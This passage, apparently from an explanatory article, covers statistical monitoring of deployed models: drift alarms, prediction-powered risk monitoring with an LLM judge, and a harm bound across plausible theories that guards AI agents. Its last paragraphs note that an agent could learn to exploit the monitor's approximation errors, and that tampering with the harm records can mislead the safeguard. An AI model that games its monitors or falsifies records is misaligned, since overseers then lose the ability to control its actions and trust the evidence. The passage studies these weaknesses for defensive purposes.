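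A smaller deterioration could go unnoticed forever. If the share of severe patients doubled, the error rate would rise to 16.0%. That is more than five points above 8.5%, but still below the alarm level, which is higher because the hospital was unsure of its original error rate. To detect the change, the hospital would need more labelled data from before deployment, since more labels from afterwards wouldn't help.

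The average since deployment also reacts slowly. If the model works normally for 1,000 patients and its error rate then jumps from 8.5% to 25%, the average takes about another 435 patients to rise by five points. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This detects recent changes sooner, but the guarantee concerns the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

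### When labels are scarce

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes an alarm that aims to detect rising errors from the inputs alone, with a controlled false-alarm rate. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that such guarantees depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check, and that the methods typically need many samples.

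One method combines a few true labels with many artificial ones, produced by another model such as a language model acting as a judge. Suppose the judge finds errors in 14% of 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 50 cases with true labels, it finds 6 of the 9 errors, so it underestimates the error rate by 6 percentage points. Adding this to the 14% gives an estimated error rate of 20%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the labelled cases correct for its mistakes. If the judge's only mistakes on the labelled cases were the three missed errors, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 using the 50 true labels alone. Matching that precision with true labels alone would take more than twice as many.

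Zhang and her co-authors' method therefore keeps Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee against false alarms while reacting sooner when the judge is good. It needs some true labels in every round, and the labelled cases must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. For example, a bank that learns about fraud four months late can't use the labels from those old payments to correct a judge's verdicts on today's payments.

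### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right model

The monitors so far all start from one description of how the system behaves, even if some of its probabilities are uncertain. Bengio and his co-authors ask what an operator can guarantee with many competing descriptions, which they call theories. Each theory has a prior probability, which the monitor updates according to how well the theory predicted the data to get the *posterior*.

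Suppose three theories remain and the agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average risk is 0.062, but if theory C is true, the real risk is 0.60, almost ten times as high. Bengio and colleagues propose using the highest risk among the plausible theories as a bound. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. Setting α = 0.2 keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.10, while lowering α to 0.04 also keeps C and raises the bound to 0.60.

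The true theory provably stays in this set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the theory's prior probability. The proof uses the same principle as the sequential test. The inverse of the true theory's posterior behaves like a gambler's money in a game without an advantage, so it is unlikely ever to grow very large. The highest risk in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk, even if the data don't come from a fixed distribution.

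The guarantee requires an extremely small α when there are many theories. In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. There were 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so the agent stayed safe but earned little reward. With intermediate values, the safeguard performed about as well as using the average risk. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. The experiment therefore confirms that the bound holds but doesn't show a practical advantage over averaging.

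Computing the posterior is the main obstacle outside such small examples. A program can update the probabilities of 1,024 theories after each observation, but a theory of how a company's computer network or a hospital works would have far too many variants to list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before deployment. But the approximation could miss the theory that predicts harm, and the proof doesn't cover that error. An agent trained to get its actions approved might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

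Later work has made part of the problem manageable for small systems. The cautious monitor of Skurka and colleagues also computes the highest risk across a set of models, and it does so in polynomial time because the models share a known list of states and differ only in their transition probabilities. The method doesn't help when the theories disagree about what the states are.

The data may also be unable to separate the theory that the "harm" record shows whether harm occurred from the theory that it shows only what the recording system logged. Both make the same predictions as long as the recording system works, so no amount of data from that period can favour the first theory. If both theories remain in the plausible set and the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would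 count as evidence against the first theory, even though it is correct.
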